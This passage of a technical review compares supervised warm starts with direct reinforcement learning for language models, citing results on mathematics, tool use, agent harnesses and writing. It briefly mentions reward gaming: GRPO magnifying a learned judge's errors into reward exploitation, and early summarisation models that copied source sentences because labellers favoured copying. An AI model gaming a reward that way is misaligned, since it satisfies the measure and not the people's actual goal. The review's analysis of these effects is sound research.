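RL alone added 8.79 points to the smaller model, but after SFT it added only 1.38. The gains from the two kinds of training largely overlapped, so the combined gain was far below the sum of the separate gains. The warm start raised the final score by 2.05 points for the smaller model and 0.56 for the larger one. With the larger model, RL alone scored slightly higher than SFT followed by RL on two of the four benchmarks. The researchers report no repeated runs, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise.

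Demonstrations helped the weaker model more, which fits the low-reward view, but neither model needed them to begin learning. The researchers call Qwen2.5-VL their base model, though the larger version already scored 66.3% on the MathVista benchmark. In *VideoAuto-R1*, by contrast, a warm start on poor reasoning about videos left Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct worse off even after RL.

The warm start had a larger effect in the CurioSFT experiments by Wang and colleagues, which began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Direct RL for 500 steps raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.2% to 47.3%. Ordinary SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached 48.5% without any RL, and SFT followed by RL reached 53.7%. On AIME 2024, direct RL scored 20.8% and SFT followed by RL scored 32.1%. Ordinary SFT clearly helped in this comparison, although Wang and colleagues motivate their work by arguing that SFT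 often gives little benefit over direct RL or even does harm.

Much of the gain probably came from the demonstrator, DeepSeek-R1. It is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its solutions, which may have contained methods that the smaller model would have found slowly or not at all. The warm-started model also had three extra passes through 46,000 problems. The benefit was much smaller outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SFT followed by RL averaged 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for direct RL.

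### Better demonstrations, smaller differences after RL

The multimodal researchers also compared several kinds of demonstrations on the smaller model.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| Correct solutions from the 32B model | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| Solutions not checked for correctness | 48.38 | 50.00 |
| Correct solutions from the 7B model | 47.45 | 50.01 |
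| A wrong solution followed by a correct one | 47.39 | 48.72 |
| A description of the image, then a solution | 46.31 | 48.94 |
| A draft, criticism of it and a revision | 45.87 | 49.54 |
| Only wrong solutions | 45.22 | 48.26 |

The gap between the best and worst warm starts shrank from 4.24 points after SFT to 2.58 after RL, so RL made up for some of the difference. Two of the seven warm starts ended slightly below RL alone. The researchers stress that a better score after SFT usually meant a better final score, which is broadly true here. But the set with drafts and criticism was second from last after SFT and rose to fourth after RL.

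Even wrong solutions raised the score after SFT by more than five points, which is similar to Gandhi and colleagues' result with Countdown. But explicit re-checking was less useful here. Training on 10,000 correct solutions containing phrases such as "re-check" gave worse results than training on 10,000 solutions picked at random from the same teacher. This may be because going over the reasoning again doesn't help a model that has misread a diagram.

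The length of the demonstrations can also affect the final result. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on the shortest solutions in a dataset and another on randomly chosen solutions. The short solutions raised accuracy faster during SFT but led to significantly lower accuracy after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, and so teach it less about reasoning. The same may be true of the short solutions in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

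### How much fine-tuning is too much

More SFT can raise a model's score before RL but lower its score afterwards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* calls this rank inversion and reports a case in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Base. The researchers trained five versions that differed only in the number of passes through the SFT data, then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO on each. The results are averages over three seeds. The middle column shows the best score from regular tests during RL, which used 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a more thorough test with 128 samples per problem.

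| Passes through the data | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The version with the best pass@1 before RL was the worst one to train further. In the regular tests, the best pass@10 fell from 80.6% to 48.1% as SFT continued. The peak moved from step 250 with the lightest SFT to step 50 with the heaviest.

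The effect was much smaller in the more thorough test. After RL, the lightest and heaviest versions were only 4.4 points apart, and the version with 1.9 passes did best. The researchers do not explain why the two tests differ. Comparing a peak score with a final one can't be the reason, because the heaviest version did better in the final test than at its peak during training. Because of this discrepancy, and because both tests used only 40 problems, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

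In the thorough test, all five versions had lower pass@10 after RL than before, meaning they were less likely to solve a problem in ten attempts. RL could still improve accuracy on a single attempt. In one seed, the lightest version's pass@1 was between 27.6% and 33.5% during RL, about double its starting rate.

The researchers attribute the inversion to entropy collapse, which eventually pushes the success rate below the 8.3% threshold. They tried two remedies, with one seed each. Adding a KL penalty lowered the best pass@10 of both the lightest and the heaviest version. Label smoothing gives every token in the vocabulary a little probability in the SFT target. It raised the heaviest version's pass@1 before RL to 60.0%, but that version's pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%.

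Scarce reward cannot explain that result. At a 60% success rate, about 98% of groups of eight would have mixed rewards. Since pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1, the success rate must have fallen from 60% to 21.4% or less by the first test at step 50, unless the two tests differed. Given the other discrepancy between the tests, the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. The researchers conclude that entropy is necessary for RL but not sufficient, because label smoothing adds randomness whether or not the extra options are good.

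The same amounts of SFT did no such damage to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base. Its best pass@10 during RL stayed between 86.1% and 89.1%, and all four versions improved slightly in the thorough test. A safe number of passes for one model may therefore be too many for another. The experiment provides little evidence about skipping the warm start, because even the version with the least SFT had a full pass through the demonstrations.

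Kang and colleagues also found that the answer depends on the model, in a far larger study with hundreds of models and more than a million GPU-hours. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, adding SFT examples raised accuracy both before and after RL. Repeating the same examples improved accuracy before RL for up to four passes, but the final result levelled off after two. For Qwen3-4B-Base, adding examples greatly improved accuracy before RL but barely changed the final result, and repeating them made the final result worse.

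One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already learned from more reasoning text in pretraining, so it had less to learn from the demonstrations. Kang and colleagues did not test this. Not all repetition was harmful. In most of their experiments, training twice on half of the examples gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

Direct RL from Qwen3-4B-Base could be both unstable and capable of a good result, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the *InftyThink+* crash, even if that run began from the same model. Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each recipe, tested several checkpoints from training and reported the best. They would therefore have scored a run that rose and then crashed by its peak.

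In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to split training data between SFT and RL. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on part of the MATH training set, using solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2, and ran RL on the remaining problems. Accuracy was highest when about 30% of the data went to SFT and gradually declined with larger shares. Li and colleagues think that too much SFT makes the model explore less.

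Their experiment doesn't show whether performance declined because SFT harmed exploration or simply because the model had less RL. The training set has 7,500 problems, so moving from 30% to 90% SFT cuts the number left for RL from 5,250 to 750. Keeping the RL problems fixed while changing the amount of SFT would separate the two explanations.

The run with no SFT also learned from the teacher, because the reward gave partial credit for following the teacher's reasoning. A program extracted the mathematical expressions from the teacher's and student's solutions and found the longest sequence that appeared in both in the same order. If the teacher's solution had ten expressions, the student's had eight and the shared sequence had six, the match would be 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or about 0.67. The reward added half of this match to the score for a correct answer. The 30% result therefore compares ways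 of dividing up a teacher's help, not learning with a teacher and learning without one.

### Judging a model before reinforcement learning begins

Accuracy after SFT can mislead developers choosing a checkpoint for RL. In one set of experiments on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Kang and colleagues found that it accounted for only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, was a better predictor. Among models trained on different SFT data, accuracy after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the final result, compared with 0.94 for pass@64. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the figures were 0.70 and 0.98. This makes sense if RL mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones.

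A second useful measure was the loss on demonstrations that the model had not trained on. If a model trains on the same examples too many times, its accuracy may keep improving while this loss rises, a sign that it is memorising. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. The measure only works for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, because otherwise the loss also reflects how closely those demonstrations resemble each model's training data.

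In *SFT Overtraining*, pass@64 ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2% across the five checkpoints, so it would not have identified the worst one. The paper recommends measuring entropy instead, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the best pass@10 during RL. But pass@1 had a slightly stronger negative correlation, −0.75, and both entropy and pass@1 changed as SFT went on. The data cannot show whether low entropy caused the poor results or was just another effect of more SFT.

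The CurioSFT experiments provide a better test because they compare different SFT methods on the same demonstrations. The alternatives to ordinary SFT are meant to address the concern that it restricts later exploration, which Chen, Liu and Meng share in *SED-SFT*. Among the alternatives Wang and colleagues tested, DFT reweights tokens by the probability the model already assigns them, PSFT limits how far SFT can change the model, and GEM discourages overconfident predictions.

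| Warm start | Entropy before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

All five warm starts beat direct RL, and CurioSFT finished five points ahead of ordinary SFT. Entropy alone does not explain the ranking. PSFT finished 3.1 points above ordinary SFT with almost the same entropy, and GEM finished behind CurioSFT despite having the highest entropy. Where the extra variety occurs may matter more than the amount, which is the assumption behind CurioSFT's design.

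CurioSFT's benefit was smaller with other models. It finished 2.3 points ahead of ordinary SFT with Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues did not report results for direct RL with either model. Their results support a milder form of the narrowing view, in which ordinary SFT wastes some of RL's potential but is still better than no SFT.

### What a matched comparison would need

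A fair test would start the warm-started and direct runs from the same named checkpoint, ideally a raw base model whose pretraining data the researchers know. Both runs should also have access to the same problems, so if the warm-started model sees 2,000 problems during SFT, the direct run should be able to use them for RL.

Matching the compute is harder because SFT and RL use it differently. Giving both models the same number of RL steps tests whether a warm start improves an otherwise fixed run, but the warm-started model also gets extra training from SFT. A second run directly from the base model should therefore get additional RL steps that use as much compute as the SFT. The compute used to generate the demonstrations also counts, unless the developer already has them.

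Researchers need to run several seeds because crashes can be intermittent. If direct RL crashed in a third of runs, three runs would all survive about 30% of the time, and the researchers might conclude that it was stable. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no crash would be less than 2%. They should report the peak and final scores of every run, because the best result shows what a method can achieve but not how often it fails.

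Using identical settings can be unfair to the base model if the learning rate and clipping limits were tuned on warm-started models. Researchers should give each route the same tuning budget, train until both curves level off, and measure pass@k with a large k as well as pass@1, since a warm start could improve one while lowering the other.

The experiment also needs to control for the source of the demonstrations. One warm start could use correct solutions sampled from the base model, and another could use solutions from a stronger teacher. If only the teacher's solutions raise the final score, the gain probably comes from skills the base model lacked. If both raise it equally, the main benefit is more likely to be a stable start. If the run without a warm start catches up once it has the extra compute, the warm start saved time but did not change the score the model could reach.

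## Tool use: whether the model loses the skill or only the format

A model that solves a mathematics problem in plain text can word its reasoning in many ways and still earn the reward. Tool use allows less variation because a program reads each call. The model has to write the function's name and arguments in an exact syntax, and one missing bracket can make a sensible call useless. It must then read the tool's output, choose the next call and write that one correctly too, often over many turns, and it usually receives a reward only at the end.

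Success can quickly become rare as such tasks get longer. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, to click through simulated app screens until it reached a target. After SFT, the model reached targets one step away in 99.7% of single attempts. The figure fell to 51.2% at two steps, 19.6% at three and 0.3% at seven. At 0.3%, only about 2.5% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. RL that rewarded only reaching the target raised the seven-step figure to 2.9%.

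The model almost never failed on one-step tasks, so its failures on seven-step tasks came from being unable to find the route, not from badly written clicks. In other runs, a model seems to have kept the skill but can no longer write its actions in a form the program accepts. Either problem can produce a score of zero. A few demonstrations or a different prompt may be enough to restore the format, but a model that has lost the skill has to learn the task again.

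### A crash into empty turns

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, by Hao, Jin and colleagues, has the best test of this distinction. They trained models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model uses several tools to handle a user's successive requests, such as booking a flight and then posting about the trip. A third of the questions were ordinary, a third lacked a function the model needed, and a third lacked a necessary detail from the user. Hao and colleagues tested the models on the remaining questions of these kinds and on a fourth set with very long contexts.

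They used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, which they call "base models" although neither is a raw base model. The reward was 1 if the whole conversation passed two checks, one on the final state of the simulated services and one on the sequence of calls, and 0 otherwise.

To follow the crash, Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- **Healthy tool call:** a complete call with matching tags and valid contents.
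- **Healthy response:** ordinary text for the user, with no stray tags.
- **Polluted text:** a response with incomplete or misplaced tool tags, or a call with an end-of-turn marker inside it.
- **Collapsed:** a turn with almost no content, such as an opening tool tag followed at once by the end-of-turn marker.

Under direct RL, the Qwen2.5 model at first kept its tool calls separate from its ordinary responses. Then fragments of tool tags appeared in the responses, and eventually most turns were empty. Hao and colleagues conclude that RL made the control tokens (the tags and markers that structure a turn) far too likely but left the model's underlying ability intact.

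This describes the crash but doesn't fully explain it, since an empty turn does not obviously earn reward. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that some turns in the training questions call for no tool at all. For example, when a user has left out a password, the model should ask for it. If the checks cover only tool calls, an empty turn would pass at that point, and if the rest of the conversation succeeded, GRPO would reinforce the empty turn along with the good calls.

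The scores below are averages over the four sets of test questions, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a correct solution added to each group | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with hints for some rollouts | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
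| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

A warm start prevented the crash in the Qwen2.5 model, but RL then added only half a point over SFT alone. The Qwen3 model still ended at zero, whether its warm start used BFCL-V3 solutions or ToolACE, a separate collection of tool-use examples. Hao and colleagues give only one score per method, so it is unclear how much chance affected the results. They scored the final checkpoint of each run. Before it crashed, the warm-started Qwen3 model had done much better than the direct run, so stopping early would have changed the ranking.

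The researchers attribute the Qwen3 crash to a format mismatch between SFT and RL. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it acts. To switch this off during RL, they inserted an empty block before each action, but the SFT examples contained no such block. The model therefore learned to write tool calls without the block and then had to write them after it. A comparison of training rewards with and without the block supports this account.

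The mismatch cannot fully explain the damage, because direct GRPO also ruined the Qwen3 model without any SFT examples. Hao and colleagues removed the empty block again when they calculated the updates. If that changed the context used to score each token, the model was learning from text it had written under a slightly different prompt, with or without a warm start.

### Adding successes did not stop the crash

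Two of the methods in the table are directly relevant to the low-reward view. In one, Hao and colleagues replaced one of the eight rollouts for each question with a correct solution, so every group contained a success, but the models still scored 1.5% and 0%.

The added success may even have made training less stable. If the other seven rollouts fail, the correct solution has an advantage of √7 (about 2.65), and the update pushes the model hard towards text it would rarely write. Hao and colleagues measured much larger drift from the starting model with this method than with ordinary RL. They also treated the borrowed solution as if the model had written it, without a correction that earlier work had used for such text. The result is therefore evidence against this way of adding successes, but a more careful version might have worked.

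The hints had a similar problem. The model wrote two of its eight rollouts with a hint in the prompt, but the update used the prompt without the hint. A tool call that was very likely with the hint could be very unlikely without it. POPE, which helped on hard mathematics problems, kept the hint in the prompt during the update.

*E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses expert solutions and the model's own attempts in the same update. The method starts some rollouts partway through an expert solution, at points where the model is unsure what to do next. It stops using the expert's help on a problem once the model's own attempts do equally well. If a continuation fails, the update doesn't penalize the expert steps it started from.

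Without that last protection, a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.4% to 15.3% on HotpotQA and from 85.2% to 48.6% on mathematics problems. Training on a plain weighted sum of the SFT and RL losses did almost as badly, with scores of 22.4% and 56.8%. These results fit the idea behind both SimpleTIR and lazy likelihood displacement, that training on failed rollouts does much of its damage by penalizing good early steps.

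### What the crashed model could still do

Hao and colleagues tested whether the skill had survived by running the Qwen2.5 models on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, whose tools and situations the models had not seen in training. They ran the benchmark once with its own format for writing calls and once with the format from training.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | ACEBench's format | Training format |
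|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GRPO alone | 24.75 | 0.0 |
| SFT alone | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO with a correct solution added to each group | 25.75 | 23.2 |
| GRPO with hints for some rollouts | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks | 8.75 | 21.6 |
| The same, with written reflections | 12.0 | 25.8 |

The crashed GRPO model scored zero in the format it was trained on but 24.75% in a different one, so it had not lost the whole skill. Something about the training format led it to write empty turns. The SFT model scored 24.1% in the format of its demonstrations but zero in the other, probably because it kept writing tool calls in the syntax it had memorised.

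"Intact" overstates what survived in the GRPO model. It scored slightly below the untrained model, so the test provides no evidence that RL taught it anything that carried over. All of its points came from the easier parts of ACEBench. On the multi-turn part, every model, including the untrained one, scored zero in ACEBench's format. The test therefore cannot show whether RL damaged the ability to plan a long series of calls, which is what Hao and colleagues had set out to train.

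On ACEBench, none of the seven kinds of training beat the untrained model in either format. SFT followed by GRPO raised the BFCL-V3 score from 3.5% to 17.25%, but it cut the ACEBench score from 31.6% to 6.5% even in the training format. SFT alone cut it only to 24.1%, so most of the loss came during RL. With just 300 training questions, SFT and RL may both have taught the model habits that helped on BFCL-V3 but on little else.

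The format does not explain every failure either. The model trained with an added correct solution scored only 1.5% on BFCL-V3 but 23.2% on ACEBench in the same format, so its failures depended on the kind of task as well as the format. A developer whose run has crashed can test the same checkpoint on other tasks and with another call format, which takes little compute, before concluding that the skill is gone.

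*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related loss of format in a project built on Qwen3-8B-Base, a true base model, though it does not name the exact starting checkpoint for this run. During RL on search tasks without SFT, the share of validly formatted responses fell and more responses ran to the length limit. RL made the formatting worse, so poor formatting at the start cannot be the whole problem. The run used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, so this kind of failure is not unique to GRPO.

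In the main experiment, one model went through four training stages: mathematics, search, online customer service and instruction following. Its score on Natural Questions, a search benchmark, reached 45.2% after the search stage, fell to 14.6% after the customer-service stage and recovered to 33.5% after the last stage, which included no search tasks. The recovery suggests that the model still had some of the skill it seemed to have lost.

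However, the same instruction-following training also raised the untouched base model's search score from 13.3% to 26.4%, so the earlier stages may account for only about the last seven points. The base model's score nearly doubled without any practice at searching, which suggests that much of its weakness was trouble following the required procedure. Mathematics training alone also raised the score, to 22.0%.

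Wang and colleagues also found that SFT typically changed the model's weights three to seven times as much as RL did. This may be why SFT is so effective at teaching a call format, and why it can also leave the model unable to use any other.

### Repairing the format during reinforcement learning

The methods that worked for both of Hao and colleagues' models alternated between RL and fine-tuning on demonstrations. After a round of RL, the researchers collected the questions on which every attempt had failed, fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to those questions, and began another round. For the Qwen2.5 model, the rounds lasted 50, 100 and 150 steps.

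This could work for two reasons. The demonstrations provide a signal on questions where GRPO has none, which fits the low-reward view. They also give the model more practice at writing valid calls before the control tokens drift too far, which fits the view that the updates themselves cause the collapse. Fine-tuning between rounds on questions the model already solves would distinguish between these explanations, because it would repair the format without adding new successes.

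The added reflections came from a much stronger teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It read each failed conversation alongside the correct calls, explained the mistake, and made up similar situations with their own correct calls. Training on this text as well raised the Qwen2.5 model from 20.0% to 25.75% but lowered the Qwen3 model from 23.25% to 19.5%. The reflections therefore don't reliably help, and where they did, the teacher's knowledge may have mattered as much as the better formatting.

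Interleaving reduced the overfitting to syntax but did not eliminate it. The two interleaved models scored 8.75% and 12.0% in ACEBench's format, while both models that had a separate SFT stage scored zero. More varied demonstrations might help further, since a model trained on several call formats should be less likely to memorise one.

Learning rates may also help explain why alternating worked better than mixing. Hao and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and the gains shrank when they cut the SFT rate to the RL level. Methods that combine demonstrations and the model's own attempts in one update have to use the same rate for both, which Hao and colleagues suggest may have contributed to those methods' instability.

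### A model that writes valid calls but stops using them

A model can keep the format but stop making good use of its tools. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) call this "interaction collapse" in *ASTER*. The model does nearly all its reasoning in text, then runs a short piece of code at the end to check the answer. Every call may be valid, but the model no longer uses the results to decide what to do next.

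Zhang and colleagues studied tool use in mathematics, with Python as the tool. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that had already had extensive reasoning training, and compared direct RL with RL after a warm start on each of three sets of demonstrations. In two of the sets, ReTool and DemyAgent, most solutions contained only one or two tool calls. The third, which they made themselves, contained many more long solutions.

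Under direct RL, the model gradually came to use the tool very little. Giving the reward only when the model had used a tool raised the number of calls for a while, but the model then settled into using it for brief checks. The warm starts on ReTool and DemyAgent did no better than direct RL in the end. Only the model trained on the third set kept using the tool heavily, and it also reached the highest accuracy.

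The three sets differed in size and in the models that generated them, so Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison within their own set of 45,000 solutions. They made one subset with at most one tool call per solution, one with at most five and one with at least nine. The subset with at least nine calls was by far the smallest, with 4,000 solutions, but it gave the best accuracy after RL. The full set came second, the subset with at most five calls third, and the subset with at most one call last.

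The smallest subset also involved the least SFT. With six passes and 128 examples per step, its 4,000 solutions take about 190 steps, compared with about 1,030 for the 22,000 solutions with at most one call. Too much SFT can harm later RL, but that does not explain this ranking, because the full set took about 2,100 steps and came second. Problem difficulty is not as easy to rule out, because problems that take nine calls may also be harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues showed that their set and ReTool were about equally difficult, but did not report how difficult the subsets were.

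The warm start made the model much worse at first.

| Model | AIME 2025, before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 19.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter model began RL with a success rate 18 points below its score before SFT, but finished well above that score. Some of the gain comes from having a tool, because the scores before SFT are for reasoning without one. The warm start helped by teaching the model to work through a problem with the tool, rather than by making success more common, and RL then made that way of working accurate. The entropy measurements fit this account, because entropy during RL also stayed highest for the subset with the most tool calls.

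RL can also teach a model a strategy suited to the number of tool calls it is allowed in training, rather than simply making it better at using tools. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model with a limit of 10 calls per problem and another with a limit of 50. With only two calls allowed at test time, the 10-call copy scored 51.5% and the 50-call copy 32.3%. With 256 calls allowed, the 10-call copy scored 77.7% and the 50-call copy 83.0%.

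### When the two routes finish close together

Guo and colleagues found much smaller differences between direct RL and a warm start. They trained three instruct models to use a Python tool and a search engine, and averaged the models' scores on ten benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 30.7 | 23.9 |
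| SFT alone | 32.9 | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| Direct RL | 43.2 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 44.2 | 49.9 | 45.7 |
| E3-TIR | 46.7 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The warm start added only about a point to the final average. In the training curves, warm-started runs began with a higher reward but stagnated, while direct RL began slowly and caught up. Guo and colleagues attribute the stagnation to low entropy, and they saw the warm-started 3-billion-parameter model use its tools less as training went on. The narrowing view predicts this pattern, except that the warm-started models still finished slightly ahead.

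The demonstrations had a clearer effect on format. For the smallest model, 7.4% of tool calls were invalid after direct RL, compared with 3.8% after SFT and RL. The model was less reliable without demonstrations, but it had not lost the format, since more than nine in ten of its calls were still valid. Guo and colleagues had found that reward could collapse early in RL, so they first prepared their own method's model with a little SFT on its own outputs. If the direct runs had the same preparation, they too got a partial warm start.

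On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with up to 30 turns, direct RL scored 86.5%, compared with 81.5% for SFT followed by RL. On SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, direct RL scored slightly lower, at 63.5% compared with 65.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that SFT can be particularly harmful when each action changes the situation the model faces next. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, especially when a similar one shows the opposite result.

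After direct RL, Guo and colleagues' smallest model relied too much on its tools, making 2.52 calls per question compared with 1.82 after a warm start, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model in *ASTER* nearly stopped using them. The starting models may explain the contrast, since RL reinforced whatever already worked for each. A strong reasoning model like the one in *ASTER* can solve many mathematics problems without a tool, but a small instruct model like Guo and colleagues' often has to search for a fact it does not know.

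A warm start should matter more when the questions are so hard that a model rarely succeeds. WebSailor (2025), a project to train web-search agents, used deliberately hard questions. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, its developers linked web pages into a network, starting from obscure subjects, and wrote questions that required following several links. They also replaced names and dates with vague descriptions so that a direct search would fail. A model that often gets its tool calls wrong has almost no chance of answering such questions and earning a reward.

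A small warm start can remove that obstacle without teaching the model how to research. Li and colleagues note that most projects of this kind use a few demonstrations, mainly to teach the format for tool calls and the order of steps, and leave the rest to RL.

### Direct reinforcement learning inside a working agent

Direct RL can also work in much more complicated software. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models through two agent harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools, manage its context and handle errors. They used OpenClaw, a general assistant, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Without a warm start, RL through Claude Code raised Qwen3-30A3B from 37.1 to 51.9 on a benchmark of office and programming tasks, and the smaller Qwen3-8B from 18.5 to 42.1.

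These models were already earning reward before training, so a stall was unlikely. Song and colleagues also took several precautions against crashes. They kept the exact tokens that the model had produced, because a harness may tidy up a tool call before adding it to the conversation, and training on the tidied version would update the model on text it hadn't generated. They also corrected for the kind of numerical mismatch that crashed some of the *Ring-Zero* runs.

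Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-30A3B through OpenClaw with GRPO, once with a light warm start and once without. Both runs improved. The warm-started run began with a much higher reward, rose more smoothly and stayed ahead on the benchmark throughout. In the run without a warm start, entropy swung more widely and dropped sharply near the end. They report the comparison only as curves, which show that the warm start helped but not exactly how much. Because of the late drop in entropy, it is also unclear whether the run without a warm start would have stayed stable if training had continued.

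Song and colleagues' models lost some, but not all, of their gains in an unfamiliar harness. One model trained in a simple harness that they had built and gained 18.2 points there, but in OpenClaw it scored only 5.2 points higher than the untrained model. Another, trained in OpenClaw after a warm start, gained 17.5 points there and 9.7 in the simple harness. By contrast, Hao and colleagues' SFT model had dropped to zero in a new call format. Song and colleagues' larger model and wider range of tasks may both have helped, and a new harness does not necessarily require a new call syntax.

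Training a model in both harnesses at once can make it less dependent on either. Song and colleagues trained a single model in OpenClaw and Claude Code together, with no warm start, and compared each rollout only with others from the same harness. By the end, it matched or slightly beat the specialised models in both harnesses.

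## Generation: writing, images and video

A program can check whether a mathematics answer is right or a tool call runs, but many different essays or pictures would satisfy the same request. Developers therefore often take the reward for these tasks from a learned judge. The judge may be a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which output they would prefer, or a general-purpose model instructed to grade the work.

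A judge that gives graded scores almost never gives a whole group the same reward. Suppose four bad essays score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their GRPO advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model gets a full-sized update even though all four essays are bad. The low-reward view therefore predicts few stalls with a graded judge. But GRPO magnifies the judge's errors as much as its sound preferences, which can lead to reward exploitation.

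Some generation tasks still have a strict reward. A judge may answer only yes or no, and when a generated video shows a path through a maze, a program can check each step.

### Early training from human preferences

Some of the first experiments of this kind had no warm start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2. People compared its outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL trained GPT-2 to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. RL began directly from the pretrained model for summarisation, but after fine-tuning on books for the task of continuing a passage in a given style. The books taught the model the kind of text but not the style.

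The summarisation runs did not stall, and with 60,000 comparisons, people preferred their summaries to those from SFT models and even to human-written ones. But the models were "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source, and people did not prefer their summaries to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some of the people comparing summaries treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

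The reward model also became less reliable as the language model changed. Comparisons of the original model's outputs were enough for the style tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers had to keep collecting new comparisons during training. People preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one trained without the new comparisons.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from an SFT model instead. It wrote some of the first summaries for people to compare, and it supplied the starting weights for both the policy (the model that RL trains) and the reward model. It was also the reference for the KL penalty, which they say encourages exploration and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. Neither reason concerns the problem of a policy that rarely succeeds. The SFT model mattered in this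 pipeline mainly because it kept the policy's summaries similar enough to the training data for the reward model to score them reliably.

People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. This shows the gain from adding RL after SFT, but does not show how much SFT helped RL. Comparing the 2019 and 2020 papers does not show this either, because the later project also used larger models and supervised its labellers more closely. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the 2019 labellers liked copied text, which could explain the earlier models' copying even if a lack of demonstrations played no part.

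InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, followed the same sequence of SFT, reward model training and RL. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The main comparison includes GPT-3 and an SFT model but not RL run directly from GPT-3, so these early successes are weak evidence that a warm start is necessary.

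### Long-form writing from a base model

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai et al., 2025) ran GRPO directly on the Qwen2.5-32B base model to teach it to write texts of thousands of words. The paper averaged the advantages from three rewards. One used a reward model to score writing quality, one checked the format and penalised repetition, and one compared the length with a target range. For a 3,000-word essay, the range was 2,700 to 3,300 words, and a shorter text scored its length divided by 2,700. A 540-word attempt would score 0.2 for length, and a slightly longer one would score slightly more.

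The models were evaluated on Arena-Write, which converts wins against other models' texts into an Elo rating, and on WritingBench, where a judge scores texts out of ten.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long-form examples | 964 | 8.08 |
| Direct RL, writing immediately | 668 | 8.04 |
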